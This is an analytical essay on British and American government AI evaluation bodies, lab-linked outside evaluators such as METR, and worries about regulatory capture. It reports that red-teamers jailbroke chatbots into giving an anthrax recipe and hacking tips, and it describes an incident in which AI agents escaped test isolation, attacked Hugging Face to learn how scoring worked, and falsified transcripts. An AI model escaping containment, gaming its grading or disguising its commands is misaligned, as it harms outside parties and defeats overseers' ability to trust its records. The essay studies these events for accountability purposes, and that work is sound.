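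The taskforce's stated purpose changed during its first months. The government announced it in April 2023 with £100 million, and ministers later told the UK Parliament that the money was meant to help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI. In June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described its job as leading safety research while also seizing the technology's opportunities. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers said acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI.

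By then Hogarth had recruited researchers with experience at DeepMind and Microsoft, and others from non-profit and academic AI safety groups. His research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford. The advisory board included Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, as well as a family doctor and the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

None of the taskforce's first outside partners was a lab, but some of their help came from former lab employees. One partner, ARC Evals, whose parent organisation Christiano had co-founded, had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release for the ability to copy themselves and adapt. Heidy Khlaaf, who had earlier led the safety evaluation of a coding model at OpenAI, led the work at another partner, the security firm Trail of Bits. At the end of October, Hogarth (2023) reported that the research team's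 capacity had tripled and that the taskforce had 11 partner organisations.

### Two papers and the word "frontier"

Two papers from the spring and summer of 2023 used much of the vocabulary that the government adopted that autumn. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) proposed that developers test whether a model has abilities that could cause extreme harm, and whether it is inclined to use them that way. Its examples of extreme harm included tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, persuasion, acquiring weapons, building other AI systems and escaping from the computers a model runs on.

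Test results would inform decisions about whether to keep training a model, whether to release it and how tightly to guard it. Shevlane and colleagues wanted outside researchers and auditors to run tests as well, but they thought nothing could replace a developer's own tests, because the developer's staff know the model's design and have deeper access. Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at labs: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic. Google DeepMind (2023) announced the paper on 25 May as its latest work, written with colleagues elsewhere.

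*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July, with a smaller share of lab authors. Six of its 24 authors listed OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and its two corresponding authors worked at think tanks and a university. Seven people were authors of both papers. The July paper defined frontier models by how dangerous they might be, as "highly capable foundation models" whose abilities could pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks.)

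When UKTN (2023) reported the taskforce's change of name in September, it defined frontier models in terms that differed from the July paper's by only a few words. The definition seems likely to have come from the government, and if so, an official probably adapted it from the paper.

For the summit, the UK government used a different definition. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models, and did not mention danger. This is closer to the May paper, which had loosely placed the frontier at models near or above the average ability of the best existing systems. The government acknowledged that it was building on definitions used by "various civil society and corporate actors", but did not name them. In a companion paper, the Government Office for Science (2023) called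 the result "the government's chosen definition".

The summit's agenda also resembled the May paper. Shevlane and colleagues had concentrated on misuse and on models that act against their makers' intentions, leaving out harms that depend mainly on wider social forces and harms from models that perform their tasks badly. The government chose misuse and loss of control, and left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other forums. It said that bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were already working on those harms, whereas Shevlane and colleagues had argued that misuse and misalignment needed a new kind of test.

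The government followed neither paper completely. It included specialised systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering, which *Frontier AI Regulation* had excluded. That paper also counted highly persuasive disinformation among the dangerous capabilities, whereas the summit organisers put misinformation outside their main focus. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from October 2023, covered a wider range of harms than the summit did, including bias and effects on jobs. It called catastrophic loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Its notes cite Shevlane and colleagues once, for a passage on the limitations and hazards of testing, and do not cite *Frontier AI Regulation*.

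Several people link the papers to the government's work:

- Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, was an author of both papers and is now the Institute's chief technology officer.
- Divya Siddarth, also an author of both, joined the taskforce on secondment to help develop tests of social effects.
- Bengio and Christiano were authors of the May paper, sat on the taskforce's advisory board and reviewed the government's discussion paper.
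- Sara Hooker, an author of the July paper who worked at the AI company Cohere's research arm, also reviewed the discussion paper.

The reviewers also included people who had no part in either paper, such as Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about claims of catastrophic risk.

The two papers probably influenced the government, but this evidence doesn't establish how much. The papers came first, the September wording is very close to theirs, and the government admitted borrowing from companies and others. But the similarities could also reflect conversations that informed both the papers and the government. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September, and the chief executives had spoken to Sunak directly. The word "frontier" was also in wide use by then, and four companies had named their Frontier Model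 Forum in July. Settling the question would require the drafts and emails of the officials who wrote the summit papers.

The government also left out much of what the July paper proposed. The paper had argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and had considered registration, reporting duties, enforcement powers and licences. Britain adopted the term and the tests but made none of this compulsory. If lab researchers' framing prevailed, it did so without the measures most likely to cost their employers money. This doesn't prove that the labs got what they wanted, because its authors had signed as individuals and Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress for licensing that May.

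### The Bletchley summit

The government limited the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to around 100 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Beforehand, it ran four workshops with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK to bring in other views. The first roundtable listed in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) covered risks to global safety from the misuse of frontier AI.

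On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union discussed safety testing with company leaders. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among the companies. The governments agreed that they had a role in making sure external tests took place. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving responsibility for judging a model's safety "solely with the companies". The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an international report on the state of the science.

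The taskforce became a permanent institute the same day. Hogarth stayed on as chair and the advisory board continued, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

### Money, staff and missing information

The AI Security Institute now has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Leung, who is also the prime minister's AI adviser, previously led OpenAI's governance team. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was GCHQ's chief AI officer.

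Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. That is high for the civil service, but The New York Times reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some describe the job as a "tour of duty". The pay gap may affect both how many people apply and which people do. Those who accept such a large pay cut are probably more worried about AI than the average researcher, which would give the staff a shared outlook even if none of them owned shares in a lab.

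The Institute has no regulatory power, and the labs do not tell its researchers how they build and train their top models. The researchers can therefore test what a finished model does without knowing which data or training methods made it behave that way. That information might help them decide what to test for, or judge whether a fix had removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it.

The Institute's research areas still resemble the list that Shevlane and colleagues drew up in 2023. They include cyberattacks and whether models can copy themselves, conduct AI research, or manipulate people. Beyond testing individual models, the Institute also studies how to make society more resilient as AI spreads through important sectors.

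### How a joint test works

A joint test starts when a lab agrees to give the Institute access to a model, often before its release. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Both companies provided deep access to their models, along with non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Testers who know how a safeguard works can target the weak points that a determined attacker would find after weeks of trial and error.

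The testers then try to make the model do something dangerous. A reporter from The New York Times watched four of them ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it gave them a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. Other tests measure ability rather than safeguards, for example by giving a model a long hacking task and seeing how far it gets.

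Next, the Institute reports the problem to the company. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, said that companies try to fix the weakness and then report back. This makes the models safer, but it also means the testers work closely with the people whose product they are judging. The Institute lists supporting companies' "safety-related decisions" among the benefits of its access.

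Testing does not always lead to publication. In May 2024, *Our fourth progress report* announced the AI Security Institute's first published results, from tests of models that were already public. The Institute has published a good deal since, but it keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. There is a good case for secrecy, because some findings would help attackers. However, the Institute did not explain in its account of the joint work whether a lab can delay or veto publication, so when no results appear for a model, outsiders can't tell whether the testers found nothing.

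Because access is voluntary, a lab can withhold a model, or give testers less time or fewer details of its safeguards. Another government can also interfere, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026 when it asked two labs to withhold models.

### Results the labs did not supply

The Institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In spring 2026, Davies's team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. OpenAI's testers might have found the same weakness, but would have had less reason to publicise it. The result went beyond the company's assurances, but contradicted them only if OpenAI had claimed that the safeguards would withstand attack for longer.

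Independent tests are also useful when a lab says its model is dangerous, as Anthropic did in April 2026 about Mythos, which it withheld from general release. A company can gain attention, and possibly customers, from a reputation for building very powerful models, so there was reason to check the claim. The Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. In other tests that spring, it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human would usually need. These results, from testers the labs do not pay, support the labs' warnings about hacking.

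The Institute has also investigated risks that some labs rank lower. In 2025 it published a study which found that chatbots can change people's political opinions. OpenAI's list of capabilities leaves out manipulation, so a government that tested only for those capabilities would have missed this. The Institute is therefore independent of one company's priorities, but lab researchers may still have influenced its thinking, since Shevlane and colleagues had put persuasion on their list in 2023.

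### The Lords' warning

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". The committee thought capture could result from lobbying, or from officials without technical knowledge depending on a narrow pool of private-sector experts. Groupthink could cause similar problems. Any of these might produce rules that favoured certain companies over the public, for instance by keeping new competitors out of the market. This definition of capture is broader than Carpenter and Moss's, which requires the industry to have deliberately sought the policy change.

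Some of the committee's evidence came from people with interests of their own. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that "speculative claims of AI risk" could help large companies form a cartel under government protection, but it invests in start-ups and so has good reason to oppose rules that burden them. Neil Lawrence, who holds a DeepMind-named professorship at Cambridge, also saw a very serious danger of capture, and his warning is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

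The committee thought the government had moved too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes safety. It considered catastrophes unlikely within three years but possible, and fears about human extinction exaggerated. Two years later, Mythos is some evidence that the early attention to dangerous capabilities was worthwhile, although the peers had themselves listed cyber security among the immediate risks. They also wanted compulsory safety tests for the models with the greatest potential for harm, and called it naïve to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms.

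The committee encouraged the government's ties with industry but wanted stronger safeguards in the department and its regulators. Officials could measure how new policies and standards affected competition, have critics challenge proposals before ministers adopted them, train more staff in the technology, and publish proposed standards and benchmarks for consultation. These measures were aimed at shared assumptions as well as financial interests. For example, an outside critic might ask why a test covers one risk and not another, a question that a list of shareholdings would not raise.

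The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2024), replied on 17 April that everyone joining the Institute's research unit had to declare conflicts of interest, which the department then handled under a process agreed by its most senior civil servant. She also promised to recruit experts on the social effects of technology. The committee's chair, Tina Stowell, was disappointed. Stowell (2024) answered on 2 May that protection against capture "needs to go beyond declaring interests", and that even an unfounded perception of closeness to technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust.

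Donelan (2024) wrote again two weeks later, arguing that the government had brought expertise in-house "without compromising our impartiality", and that the Institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. This was a reasonable answer to the complaint that officials relied on outside advisers, but it did little to address the worry about groupthink, because hiring from a narrow pool just brings the same narrow group into government. The Institute's lack of power makes groupthink less of a concern, but Donelan also expected it to provide "foundational insights" for how Britain governs AI.

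By November 2024 a new government was in office and the department had published the interests of key senior figures. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), Stowell welcomed the disclosure and repeated her warning about capture. She did not mention any progress on the measures that went beyond disclosure, such as having critics challenge policies.

### Ian Hogarth's shares

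The committee had used Hogarth as its example of a conflict of interest. He had invested in several AI companies, including Anthropic, before he led a body that would test their models. The peers saw no link between his investments, his appointment and the change in government policy, and they commended him for accepting a financial loss. But the government had set no deadline for confirming that he had resolved the conflicts, and had published too little about how he would do so. The committee recommended a public statement within six months of such an appointment.

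*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four of his investments as directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. As agreed, Hogarth sold his shares in the first three and arranged to receive no personal gain from the fourth. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although the department had not considered it in scope.

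The most useful part of the agreement was that he sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than their value on the day of sale. He therefore could not profit from any rise in the companies' value between his appointment and the sale, including one caused by his own decisions, and had no financial reason to delay the sale or to favour Anthropic in the meantime.

Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion, 225 times as much. At that rate a £10,000 holding would have grown to £2.25 million, though the real gain would be smaller because the company has issued new shares to later investors. Hogarth said that he had a mortgage and that selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all". A chair who had kept such a stake would have had a very large financial interest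 in one of the companies his staff were testing.

After the sale, Hogarth remained a partner at the investment firm Plural, but agreed to stand aside from its decisions about companies directly within the Institute's scope. He also gave up any direct economic interest in those companies, except passive minority holdings through collective funds. He agreed to stay out of government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information from his role with outside interests. Outsiders can verify a sale more easily than they can verify recusal or confidentiality.

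Selling shares also doesn't address the jobs that staff may take later. If researchers treat government work as temporary, some will probably return to the labs, and they may not want to antagonize future employers. When the taskforce was set up, Hogarth said that its appointees would be subject to the standard civil service rules on jobs taken after leaving government. Such rules can delay or restrict a move to a lab, but testers may still hope to work at one later.

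## The US testing centre and the dispute over outside evaluators

In Britain, complaints about the testers' ties to the labs were mostly about shareholdings and disclosure. The American government went further in April 2026, when it removed the new director of its testing centre within days of hiring him, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. This cut a tie to a lab, but the centre did not become more independent. Over the following months, it stopped publishing its results and came under closer White House control.

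The centre has always been part of NIST, but it has had three names. The Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Joe Biden's instructions, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes President Trump's preferred term for AI.

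### Testing by agreement

Like its British counterpart, the institute could test unreleased models only if their makers agreed. Under Biden, leading AI companies promised to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

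ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles into walls, publish the data and set national standards. A lab that disliked the institute's findings could decline to renew the arrangement.

The institute had staff who knew the labs well. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He contributed to the now standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the British taskforce. At the American institute he worked on evaluating frontier models, including their abilities relevant to national security, and on ways to reduce the risks. He stayed on as a senior technical adviser after the change of administration.

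When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first name change, he complained that people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In *NIST Announcements*, a presentation to NIST's advisory committee that month, Burkhardt (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research.

This role is useful in practice because a lab with a worrying new model needs to know which office to call. But a body responsible for good relations with companies may hesitate to embarrass them. The old institute had the same problem because it depended on voluntary access, but the new mandate made good relations an explicit part of the job.

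CAISI did publish critical results, at least about Chinese companies. In September 2025 it reported shortcomings and security risks in DeepSeek's models, and in May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. These reports were useful to businesses choosing a model. They are weak evidence that CAISI would have criticised an American lab as openly, because anyone could download DeepSeek's models and the results suited an administration that wanted to show America was ahead.

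### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run CAISI. He had worked at OpenAI and, from December 2024, at Anthropic. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Burns was apparently still going through onboarding. The two accounts are compatible, since the department did not explain why it had changed its mind.

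The administration was then in a legal fight with Anthropic. The company had told the Pentagon that it could not use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply chain risk. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

There were legitimate reasons to be cautious about Burns. He would have gone almost directly from Anthropic to judging its models, and probably those of its main competitors. If he owned Anthropic shares, the government could have made him sell them, as Britain did with Ian Hogarth. Recusal would have been harder, because a director who stood aside from everything involving Anthropic would have missed much of the centre's work.

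But if the Post's account of Burns's removal is right, the White House was objecting to one company with which it had quarrelled rather than to conflicts of interest in general, and a former employee of a friendlier lab might have kept the job. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and neither MeriTalk nor Mitchell mentions any objection to that.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. Before that he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. None of the jobs MeriTalk lists for him was at an AI company.

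Fall resigned in July, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* quotes a Commerce official as saying his appointment was always meant to be temporary, though the department's April statement had simply called him the next director. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so in early November.

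### Closer to the White House

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that gave much of the government's most sensitive testing to other agencies. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The agencies would also decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

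A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but argued that published results help outside researchers and companies improve their own tests. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

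Some of this work has to stay secret, as it does in Britain, but a general halt to publication is harder to justify because it also covers results that wouldn't help an attacker. The government may still know as much as before, but everyone else has to rely more on the labs' own system cards.

Budd wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited them to help manage the centre in about April, around the time of Burns's removal, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce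 Department.

Two anonymous former officials told ABC News that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the administration would politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or tone down findings to please technology companies. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

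None of these reports describes the White House changing a finding. But because the centre no longer publishes, outsiders would be unlikely to notice such a change. The centre's staff could be unable to contradict their political superiors in public even if they had no obligations to Anthropic or OpenAI.

Those superiors also want the companies to do much of the work themselves. In September, Trump asked leading labs for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. His new Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its head, Jay Clayton, may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Political control of the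 centre could therefore increase the labs' influence if the White House is sympathetic to them.

By August, OpenAI had publicly asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, even as the centre's superiors were restricting it. This suggests that the labs did not all want a weak tester. OpenAI might benefit from a federal seal of approval, or it might hope that a credible federal body would discourage states from passing their own rules.

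The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. METR, a private US nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates incidents, raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Those commitments may cover several years, so they aren't directly comparable with an annual budget, but METR now has access to far more money than the government centre.

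### Paul Christiano's second post

On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as joining the company's board as well, but according to the foundation he is only a non-voting observer there. He also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI and has the final say over releasing new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*.

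Christiano stayed in government when he took the post. The foundation describes him as a senior adviser at CAISI who will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. The recusal from evaluations is needed because an OpenAI board member could also have an interest in how the government judges OpenAI's competitors. But it excludes him from the centre's main job, which is also the work he is best qualified to do.

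Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies are hiring senior officials to influence regulation. Christiano is an odd choice for that purpose, because when he joined he warned that AI could soon create a real risk of catastrophic loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. His appointment could make OpenAI safer if the committee uses its power to delay releases.

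The effect on other officials may matter more than anything Christiano does for OpenAI in Washington, because government testers now have a prominent example of the positions labs may offer them. It is also awkward that the administration reportedly rejected Burns as director because of a past job at one lab, while the centre kept Christiano as an adviser when he was helping to govern another. Advisers can recuse themselves more easily than directors, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

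### Six days at OpenAI

While the government's centre had no permanent director, a private group investigated a serious AI incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tests called ExploitGym, in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer) try to break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

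Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the tests, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A government programme that tested only models about to be released could have missed it.

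The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) records that OpenAI was not the only lab with such a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four break-ins by AI models. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet.

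OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its main findings. It also gave access to two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of their work in unusual detail, so readers can judge how independent it was.

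The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, how much damage the attack had done, how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They also left out a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems.

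OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. They had at first about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. When they pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice and provided a much broader set. In six days they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and restricted.

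METR had argued in July that a thorough investigation would need more than this. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, reconstruct events from complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the records and the interviews, but not the main model or the training data.

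OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed at most 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They state on the first page that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because it would have let them warn readers about an important omission even if they could not describe it.

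The people OpenAI chose published findings that were unflattering to the company. Agents frequently recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they did not try to alert a human. They also worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small-scale examples of this.

However, a footnote by Wijk and colleagues gives better evidence of METR's dependence on AI companies than anything its critics found. They write that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging labs from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the work, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about whether labs would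 invite outsiders again.

METR also took no payment for the investigation, but in six days it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, equal to 4 per cent of the federal centre's annual budget. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues thought humans alone could not have investigated so much data in the time available, but they could not rule out that the model had misled them. Perrigo (2026) also highlights this weakness in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*.

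### The case against METR, and its reply

By September, Senator Josh Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, IAPP reports. METR's president gave the Senate written testimony later that month. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading labs.

METR began as the evaluation team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in 2023. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Christiano, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Critics also objected to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has directed a lot of money towards preventing AI catastrophes.

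METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs, and that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation had ended. METR lists foundations, wealthy individuals and the British AI Security Institute among its supporters, and it does not accept donations from employees of frontier labs. However, it uses free access to the labs' models for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so the companies support its work in kind.

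The dates are also correct. The investigators' last visit ended on 16 August, METR published on 26 August and OpenAI's foundation announced the appointment on 9 September. But boards usually take time to recruit members, and METR's reply, as Curi reports it, does not cover when the discussions with Christiano began. There is no evidence that the prospect of his appointment affected the report. If those discussions overlapped with work on the report, readers should have known, even if the investigator behaved perfectly.

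In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that September, Dario Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a building with lab staff. Gyges thought METR would fail the independence rules for financial auditors, had too few people, and had only authority that Anthropic could withdraw.

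The last objection seems the most serious, and it would apply equally to evaluators with no friends in the industry. METR could recruit people from outside the AI safety community and move to another building, but it would still need permission to enter a lab, whereas a bank can't turn away its government supervisor.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that promotes independent testing. Several of these organisations share board members, advisers or donors. The chief executive of one, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked for Longview, a philanthropic group whose pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman regards predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims, so the disagreement is partly about the evaluators' beliefs rather than their finances.

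*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a more practical criticism, of the forum's written standard for independence. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its rules on family and friends are lenient. Donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. The standard also cannot deal with an evaluator's hope that a favourable report will lead to another invitation. The forum could fix most of these gaps by rewriting its rules, but that hope would remain a problem as long as the labs choose their evaluators.

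METR's record suggests that it doesn't go easy on the companies. In 2026 its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a Redwood employee. According to METR, they found new vulnerabilities both times. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside four companies. These findings are evidence of competence and some willingness to criticise, but they can't show what METR might have found without limits on its access.

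### How small is the pool?

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. Much of this is true. If the government excluded everyone who had worked at a lab, lived with a lab employee or taken money from a donor worried about AI, it might have few experienced evaluators left.

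The argument is weaker for some of the work. Interpreting thousands of pages of an agent's reasoning requires rare skills, but finding out why OpenAI's security failed, who knew about the risk and whether managers responded properly is closer to an ordinary accident investigation. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded most of those questions, though security specialists with no connection to the AI safety community could have helped answer them.

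Other organisations, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, already evaluate AI for their clients. Eric Syphard, its head of AI, complained to Curi that many existing tests measure only performance and ignore, for example, how often a model writes insecure code. He was promoting a service his company sells, but people from outside the usual group of evaluators may well think of risks that METR would rank lower. A team that combined them with former lab researchers would also be more likely to question either group's assumptions.

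Some proposals were less promising. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review one another's models. Reviewers would then have a commercial reason to be harsh, and labs would have a reason to hide their best work. A White House official thought the leading companies should agree among themselves on what they wanted. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, welcomed the companies' transparency efforts but thought relying on their goodwill was not enough.

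In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise by pledging to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI said that it was meeting its commitments under its accord with the White House. Both the pledge and the accord were voluntary, so nobody could compel the company to meet the more demanding of the two.

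### Three proposals for government evaluators

Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would replace some of this goodwill with legal authority. None was law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. States could keep their own stronger laws.

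- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could test models and block dangerous ones, but developers would have no federal standard that they were bound to meet beforehand.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. That resembles the licensing Altman requested in 2023 and opposed two years later. A check at release would not by itself have covered the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.
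- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the problem in METR's footnote, because a government evaluator with a legal right to be there would not depend on the labs to invite it back. The government would still have to find qualified people, many of whom would probably come from the labs or from groups such as METR. Its rules on shares, family ties and later jobs would need to be stricter than the ones Bak-Coleman criticises, but still allow people with experience to serve.

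Legal powers over the labs would also not protect evaluators from their own superiors. MeriTalk reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to make the existing centre a permanent part of NIST by law. That would make it harder to abolish, but it could still lose its director in a week or be ordered to stop publishing. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the reasons for dismissing a director and require the centre to publish whatever it could safely release. Without such protections, the new regulator would face the same pressure, because all three proposals place it in the department whose secretary invited two White House officials to help run the existing centre.

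## The International AI Safety Report

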